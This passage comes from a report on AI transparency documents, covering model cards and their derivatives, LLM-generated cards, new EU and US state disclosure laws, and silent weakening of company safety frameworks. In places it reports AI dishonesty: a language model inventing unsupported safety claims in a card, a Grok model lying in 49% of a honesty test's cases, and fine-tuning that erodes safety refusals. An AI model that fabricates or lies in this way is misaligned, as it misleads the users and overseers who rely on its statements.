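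The 30% is only a rough measure of how many cards software wrote. It leaves out cards whose developers deleted the comment as instructed, and it may include a few that used the phrase about something else, such as their data. The phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not in those of merged or quantized models, so Laufer and colleagues concluded that the text came from the software used to make the first two. Other software writes cards with different wording. For example, Mergekit, a popular program for merging models, produces a card that introduces the model as a merge made with Mergekit.

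Licences also changed between parent and child in about 15% of some 320,000 cases, usually to less restrictive terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When the child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which prohibits particular uses. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Some developers may also have picked a familiar licence without reading the parent's.

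### Why siblings resemble each other

Laufer and colleagues found that models derived from the same parent were more similar to each other than to that parent. This would be surprising if each developer copied the parent's text and changed it independently.

Suppose a parent model's card has 100 sentences, and two developers each replace 20 of them at random with sentences of their own. Each new card shares 80 sentences with the parent's card. The new cards share only about 64 with each other, because both developers have to keep a sentence for it to appear in both cards, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If both developers instead use a program that replaces the same 20 sentences with the same standard text, each card still shares 80 sentences with the parent's, but the two new cards are identical. Sibling cards can therefore be more similar to each other than to the parent's card only if their developers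 tend to make the same changes.

A shared tool would produce this pattern, but so would a shared pressure, such as demand for English-language models, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The standard phrases in the cards are better evidence that tools caused at least part of it. Similarities that come from using the same program are not a sign that developers imitated each other.

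For their main result about siblings, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, not the text of the cards. They counted the terms for each model, gave more weight to rare ones, and calculated how similar the resulting lists were. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison on the full text of the cards and found the same general pattern. The results on licences come from metadata alone, while those on length and standard phrases come from the cards.

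Some of the similarity in metadata exists by definition, because each fine-tuned model has a tag that names its parent. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent therefore always share a tag that the parent lacks. This makes comparing card text more convincing, though a program that writes cards will also name the parent in each one.

The average for siblings also mostly describes a few very popular parent models, because large families contribute so many sibling pairs. A parent with 500 children has 500 parent-child pairs but 124,750 sibling pairs. The whole dataset had about 191,000 parent-child pairs and 120 million sibling pairs. One developer may also upload dozens of versions of the same model with nearly identical cards, which would be copying from the developer's own earlier work.

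### Safety information in popular models' cards

Cards for popular models are usually longer. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that the median card length was 451 words for the most downloaded tenth and 234 for the bottom 80%. The popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and software. These features help developers run a model but give little information about its risks.

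*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines safety information in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two models had a card, and 75% had fields specifically about safety. The number of safety-related words had almost no connection with a model's popularity and varied much more by developer. Cards from Meta and Google had many such words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Cards from the same developer also tended to have similar text overall, just as the large AI companies reuse their own earlier system cards.

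The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues compared popular models with a much larger group of obscure ones, while Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular ones. Counting safety words is also a crude measure, because it treats a vague warning the same as a detailed test result.

Downstream developers can miss a parent model's rules even if they read its card carefully. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the model cards or licence terms. Only 21% of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy that their documentation mentioned. Cards also rarely disclose in any standard way that the developer trained the model on another model's output. Someone who adapts such a model can't tell whether its refusals of certain requests came from its developer or from the other model.

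Many developers would have to change their habits to adopt a new official template. Bajcsy and Keyrouz compared headings in Hugging Face cards with a draft standard from a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency. They set a very low bar, counting a card as a match if a single heading overlapped by at least a quarter of its length with one in the draft. By that measure, 54% of the cards for 39 highly popular models matched the draft's template for models, compared with 35% of the cards for 92 more typical models.

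*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. Only about 20 covered interpretability, or how the model arrives at its answers. As in the 2022 data, the best-covered subjects include facts that a program can read from its own files.

### Cards written by language models

A language model can write the parts of a card that a simple training program leaves blank. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two ways of doing this on 48 popular models with long cards. In the first, a Google model rearranged each existing card under a standard set of headings. In the second, a newer Google model wrote each card from scratch, using the files published with the model being described and any research paper about it.

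The rearranged cards kept a median of 93.8% of the individual facts in the originals, but about 10% of their sections contained something invented or misread. These errors were most common in the sections on ethical considerations and intended users, each of which was affected in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, the language model copied the template's description of what the ethics section should contain into the section itself. In the card for one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that the original card did not support.

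These errors are worse than an unfilled placeholder in one respect. A reader can see that "More Information Needed" is a gap, but a fluent paragraph about ethics looks as if the developer had thought about the subject. Toma and colleagues consider the additions easy to spot and low-risk, but they checked each card against a detailed list of facts from the original, which an ordinary reader doesn't have.

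Toma and colleagues reported that 26 of the 48 cards written from scratch were entirely correct, and that the rest had errors in one to three sections. Language models made these judgements, and the researchers did not check every verdict themselves. One of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the cards and may be lenient towards its own mistakes.

The new cards, written by a language model, also scored about 0.9 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals. Some of the highest scores came from sections that were often empty in both versions, so a high score can mean that neither the model nor the developer reported anything.

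The results probably don't carry over to most derivatives. Toma and colleagues excluded derivatives because their cards often contain text from the parent model's card. They also found that research papers were the most useful source for writing a card, and a hobbyist's fine-tuned model rarely has one. Newer language models may make fewer errors, but if nobody ran safety tests on a derivative, there are no results for them to report.

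### Two derivatives beside their parents

A derivative that does keep its parent's card may present safety results that describe another model. Toma and colleagues mention the card for a quantized version of Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which combines text from parent and child. A developer known as TheBloke, who published quantized versions of many popular models, made this one so that people could run it on ordinary computers.

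R1 1776 is a commercial example. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, made it in February 2025 from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 further to answer questions about those subjects, released the resulting model's weights and sold access to it.

| | Quantized Llama 2 7B Chat | R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat | DeepSeek-R1 |
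| Change to the model | Less precise weights | Further training on censored subjects |
| Kept from the parent's card | Meta's text, under a separate heading | The licence and the parent's name |
| Added | A list of files, memory requirements and instructions | The purpose of the change and tests of its effect |
| Dropped | Little | DeepSeek's benchmark tables and advice on use |
| Safety results | Meta's, for the original weights | None for dangerous requests |

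TheBloke kept Meta's safety results and clearly labelled the text as the original model card. They include a test for toxic language on which the chat model scored almost perfectly. Meta ran that test on the original weights, and TheBloke's card contains no new one. The same score appears on the page for all the files, which range from about eight bits per weight down to about two. An eight-bit version probably behaves almost exactly like the original, but a two-bit version has lost much more information, and its behaviour is harder to predict.

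Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour much more. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instructions and answers that were not meant to be harmful. It then complied with more harmful requests. A developer who did the same and kept Meta's results in the card would be publishing figures that no longer described the model. The inherited text already included Meta's advice that developers run their own safety tests before using the model in a product.

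Perplexity ran new tests only on the change it was advertising. It used more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects to check that the model no longer evaded them, and confirmed that the model still did well at mathematics and reasoning. The card has no results on whether R1 1776 would help someone make a weapon or write malicious software. These risks were worth testing because training a model to stop refusing one kind of question could plausibly make it refuse others less often. DeepSeek's card had no safety section either, so Perplexity had no earlier results to keep or compare with its own.

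*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked the cards of five currently popular models, including R1 1776, against 43 ethical requirements drawn mainly from published guidelines. All five developers explained the quality of their data, training or results, but none explained any measures to make the model safer or protect it from attack. Of five other cards that earlier researchers had praised, only one explained safety measures.

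Chae and colleagues worry that safety information becomes detached from models as developers adapt and republish them, though they do not measure how often this happens. They propose a card with fields for the parent model, any other models that influenced the training, and who tested what. They also suggest that sites like Hugging Face pass this information on automatically. Many derivatives already list their parent in the metadata, so the site could show the parent's safety results on the derivative's page, with a note that the results are for a different model.

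## When law adopts the developers' formats

Hugging Face doesn't require developers to complete its template, and until 2025 no law required frontier developers to publish a safety framework or system card. The European Union and three American states have since adopted rules that require such documents. Lawmakers took much of the content of these rules from what companies were already publishing, and some companies have begun to rewrite their documents to fit the laws.

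### The required documents

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Providers must document these models and assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable ones. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining providers in August 2026.

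Signatories complete a Model Documentation Form, which covers a model's design, its training data and the energy used to train it. They give some of this information to firms that build on the model and the rest to regulators on request. Few developers still publish energy figures, so regulators can now get figures that are usually unavailable to the public.

For models with systemic risk, signatories also write a safety and security framework and a model report. Like the voluntary frameworks, this one has tiers of dangerous capability and safeguards for each tier. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change, reports that signatories must reassess the framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

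The developer sends the model report to the AI Office when it releases a model. In the report, it must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Mowshowitz found no such conditions in the biological section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2. The public receives only a summary of the report, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

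California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must all publish a short transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework, follow it, and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a loss of control.

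New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover the same companies, and both take effect on 1 January 2027, though *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives 2028 as the start of the framework and audit duties in Illinois.

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing policy | Safety and security framework | Framework on ten topics | The same ten topics | The same ten topics |
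| Document at release | Model report to the AI Office | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

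The state laws leave most of the substance to the developer. A company must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it chooses where to set them, which tests to run and what safeguards to apply. It may also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why. Once the company has published its framework, however, California can fine it up to $1 million for each failure to follow that framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

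### What California took from company practice

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators describe publishing a framework as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. They say they made it compulsory because not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

The nine elements that METR looked for in twelve company frameworks show which parts of the practice became law:

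| Element | Frameworks that include it | Listed in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | Yes |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | Yes |
| A process for updates | 12 | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Only a review before release |
| Timing of tests | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
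| Testing for a model's full ability | 7 | No |

Of METR's nine elements, SB 53 includes all those that at least eleven companies were already following. It omits or softens the four less common ones, including both promises to stop. Legislators may have chosen the points on which companies agreed, or companies may have resisted the more expensive ones. The law also covers topics outside METR's nine, such as how a company responds to incidents and manages risks from its internal use of a model.

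The model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, was a precursor of SB 53's transparency report. Both include the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. But SB 53 doesn't require error rates for different groups, which were central to the 2018 proposal.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were more demanding. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), large developers would have had to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final version requires them to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they "approach" each topic. Meta had titled its own policy *Frontier AI Framework* seven months earlier, though the phrase is generic enough that legislators could have chosen it independently. Legislators also removed a requirement for yearly independent audits, which would have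 begun in 2030.

Politics explains some of this softening. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the successor bill as taking a "very light-touch approach".

### How the states copied one another

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed its own text in 2025, but the bill that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists California's ten framework topics in the same order and words, apart from a hyphen and the cross-references. Illinois also kept the list.

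The New York bill contains a leftover cross-reference that helps to show who copied whom. California's law exempts companies' reports on internal-use risks from public records requests, and refers to its transparency section, which requires companies to file those reports. New York moved that requirement to its reporting section, but the exemption in its bill still refers to the transparency section.

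New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, and this wording remains in the codified law, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). This small change restores some of the specificity that California had dropped. It could matter because a company that publishes one framework for all three states would have to write it to New York's standard.

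Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a growing patchwork. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the laws require nearly identical documents but differ in their deadlines, regulators and audit rules.

### Legal endogeneity

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how companies can shape the legal standard that courts later apply to them. In her theory of legal endogeneity, organisations devise a form of compliance, and courts and regulators then take that form as evidence that the organisations have obeyed the law. The law is "endogenous", or produced from within, in the sense that its practical meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

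Edelman developed the theory from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left open what an employer had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended written policies and internal complaint procedures, often as protection against lawsuits. These measures came to look like ordinary good management as more employers adopted them, and employers then cited them in court. Judges at first only mentioned them, later treated them as relevant, and eventually deferred to them, inferring fair treatment from the existence of a procedure without asking whether it worked.

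In a 1999 article, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel specialists had promoted complaint procedures as a legal defence before the courts clearly accepted them as one. The Supreme Court largely accepted the defence in two harassment cases in 1998. It ruled that an employer could defend itself against some claims by showing both that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures.

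Edelman and four colleagues then tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. *When Organizations Rule* (2011) reported that judges deferred more to employers' procedures over time, especially when the people suing had little power. This is good evidence that judges' reasoning changed, but weaker evidence about disputes in general, since most end without a written opinion. Some of the procedures that judges trusted may also have worked.

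AI safety documents fit parts of this account. Companies devised the framework, METR and other specialists helped to spread it, and legislators then made it the required format. SB 53 also lets a company use its existing system card as its transparency report if the card contains the required information. The first of the ten topics a framework must cover is how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so practices that developers agree on among themselves become a reference point for their legal duties.

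The main difference is that American employers were responding to a broad ban that already existed, while AI developers had their documents before there was any law. SB 53 also requires the document itself. If a court finds that a company published and followed its framework, it has found only that the company met that duty, not that its model is safe.

New York's 2025 text was closer to the laws Edelman studied. It banned the release of a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. A company could have offered its framework as evidence, as employers offered their complaint procedures. The replacement has no such ban, so New York gave up a broad duty of safety when it adopted California's duty to publish. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for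 Responsible Innovation argues that a federal law should require developers to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, which would give the public recourse against careless companies.

A separate Illinois bill was the clearest attempt to turn documents into a legal defence. As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company that was careless but not reckless could have escaped liability by publishing the right documents. The bill went further than the judges in Edelman's study, who could at least have chosen to examine whether a procedure worked.

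### The case for writing existing practice into law

Existing practice is among the best starting points for a legislature that wants to regulate frontier AI. Tests become outdated within months, so a statute that named specific tests would soon be outdated too. Companies already have staff who write safety frameworks, so they can comply quickly with a law that requires them, and a modest law is easier to pass. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote, even though it would have preferred federal rules.

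Legal requirements also apply to companies that might otherwise publish nothing or stop publishing, wherever they are based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. But only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, and developers below the revenue threshold do not have to publish a framework or test results. They can meet the transparency requirement with a few lines of basic facts.

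The laws also impose duties that go well beyond the voluntary frameworks. Large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. New York is setting up an office to oversee developers and charges them for the office's costs.

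Illinois goes furthest by bringing back the audits that California had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. So the shared wording hasn't prevented states from adding requirements. However, the auditor checks whether the company complied with the Act, including whether it followed its own framework, so a company with weak thresholds could pass.

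Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that California's standard will be hard to update. The group wants agencies to be able to turn the best industry practices into minimum requirements. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update one of its main definitions. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology only advises the legislature each year on updating the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. If companies invent a better way to test models, nobody in the state government can require it without a new law.

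### Developers redraft to match the law

On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic was the first major AI company to reveal how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company said it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law.

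Anthropic could have submitted its existing framework, on which SB 53 was partly modelled. Keeping that voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 compliance framework has a legal advantage, because the state can fine a company for breaking the compliance framework. Anthropic can keep more ambitious or experimental promises in the voluntary policy with less risk of a penalty, though the law's ban on misleading statements still applies to what it says about them. Readers now have to check which document contains a promise to know whether it is legally binding.

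The law has influenced the wording of the compliance framework. Zhu found that Anthropic's commitment to publish a justification within 30 days of any material update follows SB 53 almost word for word, though the company also promises a changelog, which the statute doesn't require. In March 2026, Anthropic added preliminary tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk on the EU's list but not in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The company's voluntary policy also still influences the compliance framework. In July, Anthropic revised its compliance threshold for automated AI research to match version 3.4 of the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

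Anthropic argues that SB 53 prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law does make this harder, since companies must publish and justify each material change. But they can still weaken their commitments openly, and the legal minimum may even encourage them to. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the EU Code both require a yearly review.

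xAI's framework became less specific as its language moved closer to the EU's. Until June 2026, its criteria for releasing a model included a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That was a lenient standard, but an outsider could check it. In the June version, xAI instead promises to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, which are close to the terms of the European Code. xAI published no explanation, so the link to the Code is an inference from the wording and from the date, a month before the Commission's power to impose fines began.

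These cases suggest that legal duties are making the documents' vocabulary more similar, but they don't show that readers learn more. Zhu found no fall in unannounced changes to frameworks after SB 53 took effect, though the comparison covers only eight revisions. It is too early to judge the New York and Illinois laws because companies have not yet filed anything under them.

Some of the new information will never reach the public. California keeps companies' reports on internal-use risks confidential, and even regulators may receive little detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers must disclose about internal use. It suggests reporting, for example, how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process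 a human expert reviews. From 1 January 2027, California must publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers will not be able to compare an incident with what the company had written in its system card.

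## Copying the document without the practice

A company can adapt a rival's safety framework in a few days, and a legislature can order the company to publish the result, but neither step shows that anyone there follows the framework. In their 1977 article on rationalized myths, Meyer and Rowan described the gap between formal policy and actual work as decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan argued that an organisation needs the right formal structure to look legitimate, but that this structure can interfere with its work. Many organisations respond by keeping the structure separate from the work, which is called decoupling. Managers leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. A school can then report how many students it taught instead of how much they learned. Decoupling need not be fraud, since people may believe in a policy and still have practical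 reasons to work around it.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (co-author of the 1983 paper on isomorphism) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that a gap between policy and practice is only part of the problem. They thought a gap between means and ends had become more common and more consequential. This occurs when an organisation carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy does little for its intended goal.

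An outsider can't find a gap between a company's safety framework and its practice without a specific promise and evidence of what the company did, and both are scarce. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of tests three days later than its policy required. The lapse was trivial, but the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to report it.

Other promises are too vague to break. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), quotes three companies' frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A company could use no outside testers and still say it had kept such a promise.

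xAI's former release criterion, a dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK test, illustrates the gap between means and ends. In its November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, xAI reported a rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before answering, up from 0.43 for Grok 4. The company had run the test, published the score and met its own criterion, so policy and practice matched. But a model that lies in 49% of the test's cases gives users little assurance of honesty, which was presumably the point of having a criterion.

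When nobody can easily tell whether a policy serves its goal, Bromley and Powell expect an organisation to become more complex internally, reform itself constantly and divert resources from its main purpose. Anthropic's record fits the first two predictions. It published nine versions of its framework in under three years and added a safety roadmap, risk reports, a compliance framework and a procedure for reporting breaches. But AI also changed quickly over those years, which is a good reason to revise a policy often, and some of the additions were responses to new laws.

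*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) makes the stronger claim that adding committees and procedures can reduce an organisation's control over its AI systems by scattering the authority to act. The paper has no data, and its main examples are banks, insurers and hospitals that buy AI from vendors. The argument applies less well to developers, who can at least change their own models.

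### Early and late adopters

The best-known evidence that late adopters copy a form for the sake of appearances comes from American hospitals. *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) examines total quality management, a set of practices for reducing errors and improving performance that spread from industry into medicine. It combines a survey with archival records for more than 2,700 hospitals.

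Westphal and colleagues expected hospitals that adopted the programme later to follow the pattern set by other adopters more closely. They also expected that having partner hospitals with the programme would make early adopters conform less, presumably because they could learn from those partners how to adapt the practices, but would make late adopters conform more. Finally, they predicted that conformity would make a hospital look more legitimate but run less efficiently.

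The results supported this account. Early adopters tailored the practices to gain efficiency, while later ones gained legitimacy by adopting the standard form. But hospitals chose when to adopt, so the late adopters may have differed in other ways, such as having fewer problems that the programme could fix. They also were not necessarily faking, since a hospital can run every part of a standard programme and still get little from it.

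Safety frameworks do not show the same pattern. Seven of the twelve that METR examined first appeared in February 2025, and these would be the most standard if their developers had behaved like the late hospitals. Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all nine of METR's elements, Amazon eight, xAI six, NVIDIA five and Cohere four. The seven average 7.1 elements, compared with 7.8 for the five developers that published earlier. METR counted the elements in the versions current in December 2025, so revisions made after first publication affect the comparison.

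The difference makes sense because five earlier frameworks were hardly enough to establish a standard form, and the seven February frameworks came out within about two weeks of one another, which left little time for copying. Cohere, a late adopter, fitted its framework to its own business, as the early hospitals had done. Several late frameworks leave out the more demanding promises, such as halting development, but this is not decoupling, because a company that never promised to halt isn't breaking a promise when it continues.

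Some early drafters seem to have copied the form of another developer's commitment and changed the numbers. In 2024 Naver, the fourth of the twelve to publish, planned to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic had the same type of trigger, a fixed interval or a fourfold rise in "effective compute", its measure of the resources behind a model. Naver gave no reason in its text for choosing six. Both companies dropped these triggers in 2026, according to Zhu's study of framework revisions.

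### How companies report changes to their frameworks

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found, along with each company's account of its changes. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents, and leaves out system cards. Seven developers had issued more than one labelled version, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced 12 of those revisions commitment by commitment.

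A commitment here is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however weakly. A change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Zhu classified each material change by what a person would learn from the company's account alone: announced, partly announced (the account names the subject but not the direction or substance), or silent (the account leaves the change out).

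The silent revision rate has two forms:

Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Eight of the traced revisions came with an account of what changed, and they contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were unannounced and 134 were only partly announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 64% (252/392), while the lenient rate counts only the unannounced changes and is 30% (118/392).

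| Revision | Words in the company's account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
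| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 291 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |

The other four traced revisions are all xAI's. xAI published no account of any of them, so Zhu had nothing to compare and left them out of the rate. Readers of xAI's framework are therefore worse off than these figures indicate. Counting the framework's 88 material changes as unannounced would raise the strict rate to 71%.

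Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but did not clearly identify 58 of its 86 material changes. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to be more complete, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most complete form is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked one of these redlines and found that it showed all five material changes in that revision, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned.

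Some of the unannounced changes are substantial. In its second policy, Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, which none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions. It kept only a clause on outside evaluation that it can apply at its discretion. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability, but it deleted a figure from one of them, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

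Companies sometimes announce unwelcome changes plainly. Meta wrote in its changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But in March 2025 Meta had replaced the file of its first framework without changing the version number, 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that only matched the abilities of the best existing ones.

Across all 12 revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. This is good evidence that existing commitments usually get weaker when a company revises them, but it does not show that the frameworks as a whole shrank, because it leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. Counting those, about 230 changes loosened the frameworks and about 250 tightened or added to them. Neither total shows whether a framework became safer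 overall, since losing one promise to pause could matter more than gaining a dozen promises to hold meetings.

Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions, though in one of them the gap was only two percentage points. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, so companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely. With weakenings, however, they more often named the subject without saying which way the commitment had moved. Microsoft, for instance, listed "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog without saying that reviews would become less frequent.

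### Does this count as decoupling?

Zhu considers two explanations, structural secrecy and decoupling. Structural secrecy is a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, each specialist sees only part of what is happening, so the people who write a changelog would list the changes they had in mind and miss others. This explains why accounts are incomplete, but not why they are less clear about changes that weaken the document. Decoupling predicts that bias, because an organisation that wants to look responsible will say more about what it has added than about what it has relaxed.

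The argument is reasonable, but it stretches the term. Meyer and Rowan wrote about a gap between formal structure and daily work, while Zhu compares one document with another. A company could announce every change to its framework and still ignore the framework, or announce only half the changes and follow the new text exactly. The study shows that companies describe their policies more favourably than the texts justify, but not whether their staff follow those policies.

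Zhu also declines to infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new parts. Research on other industries supports this caution. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended.

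The coding is the study's weakest point. Claude, an Anthropic model, first coded the 710 rows of commitments, and the author reviewed the disputed ones. No other person independently coded any of the rows. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed well with the final codes on whether a change was material and which way it went. On whether the company had announced the change, agreement was only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

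Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The finding about weakenings depends on that distinction, so it is less secure than it appears from the headline rates. The lenient rate was also sensitive to judgement, falling from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate falls to 49% if each section of a framework is counted once, however many of its commitments changed.

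Zhu recommends that developers list every material change and its direction. Existing legal duties to explain revisions do not require such a list. It would also make studies like this one much easier to check.

### Late and missing cards

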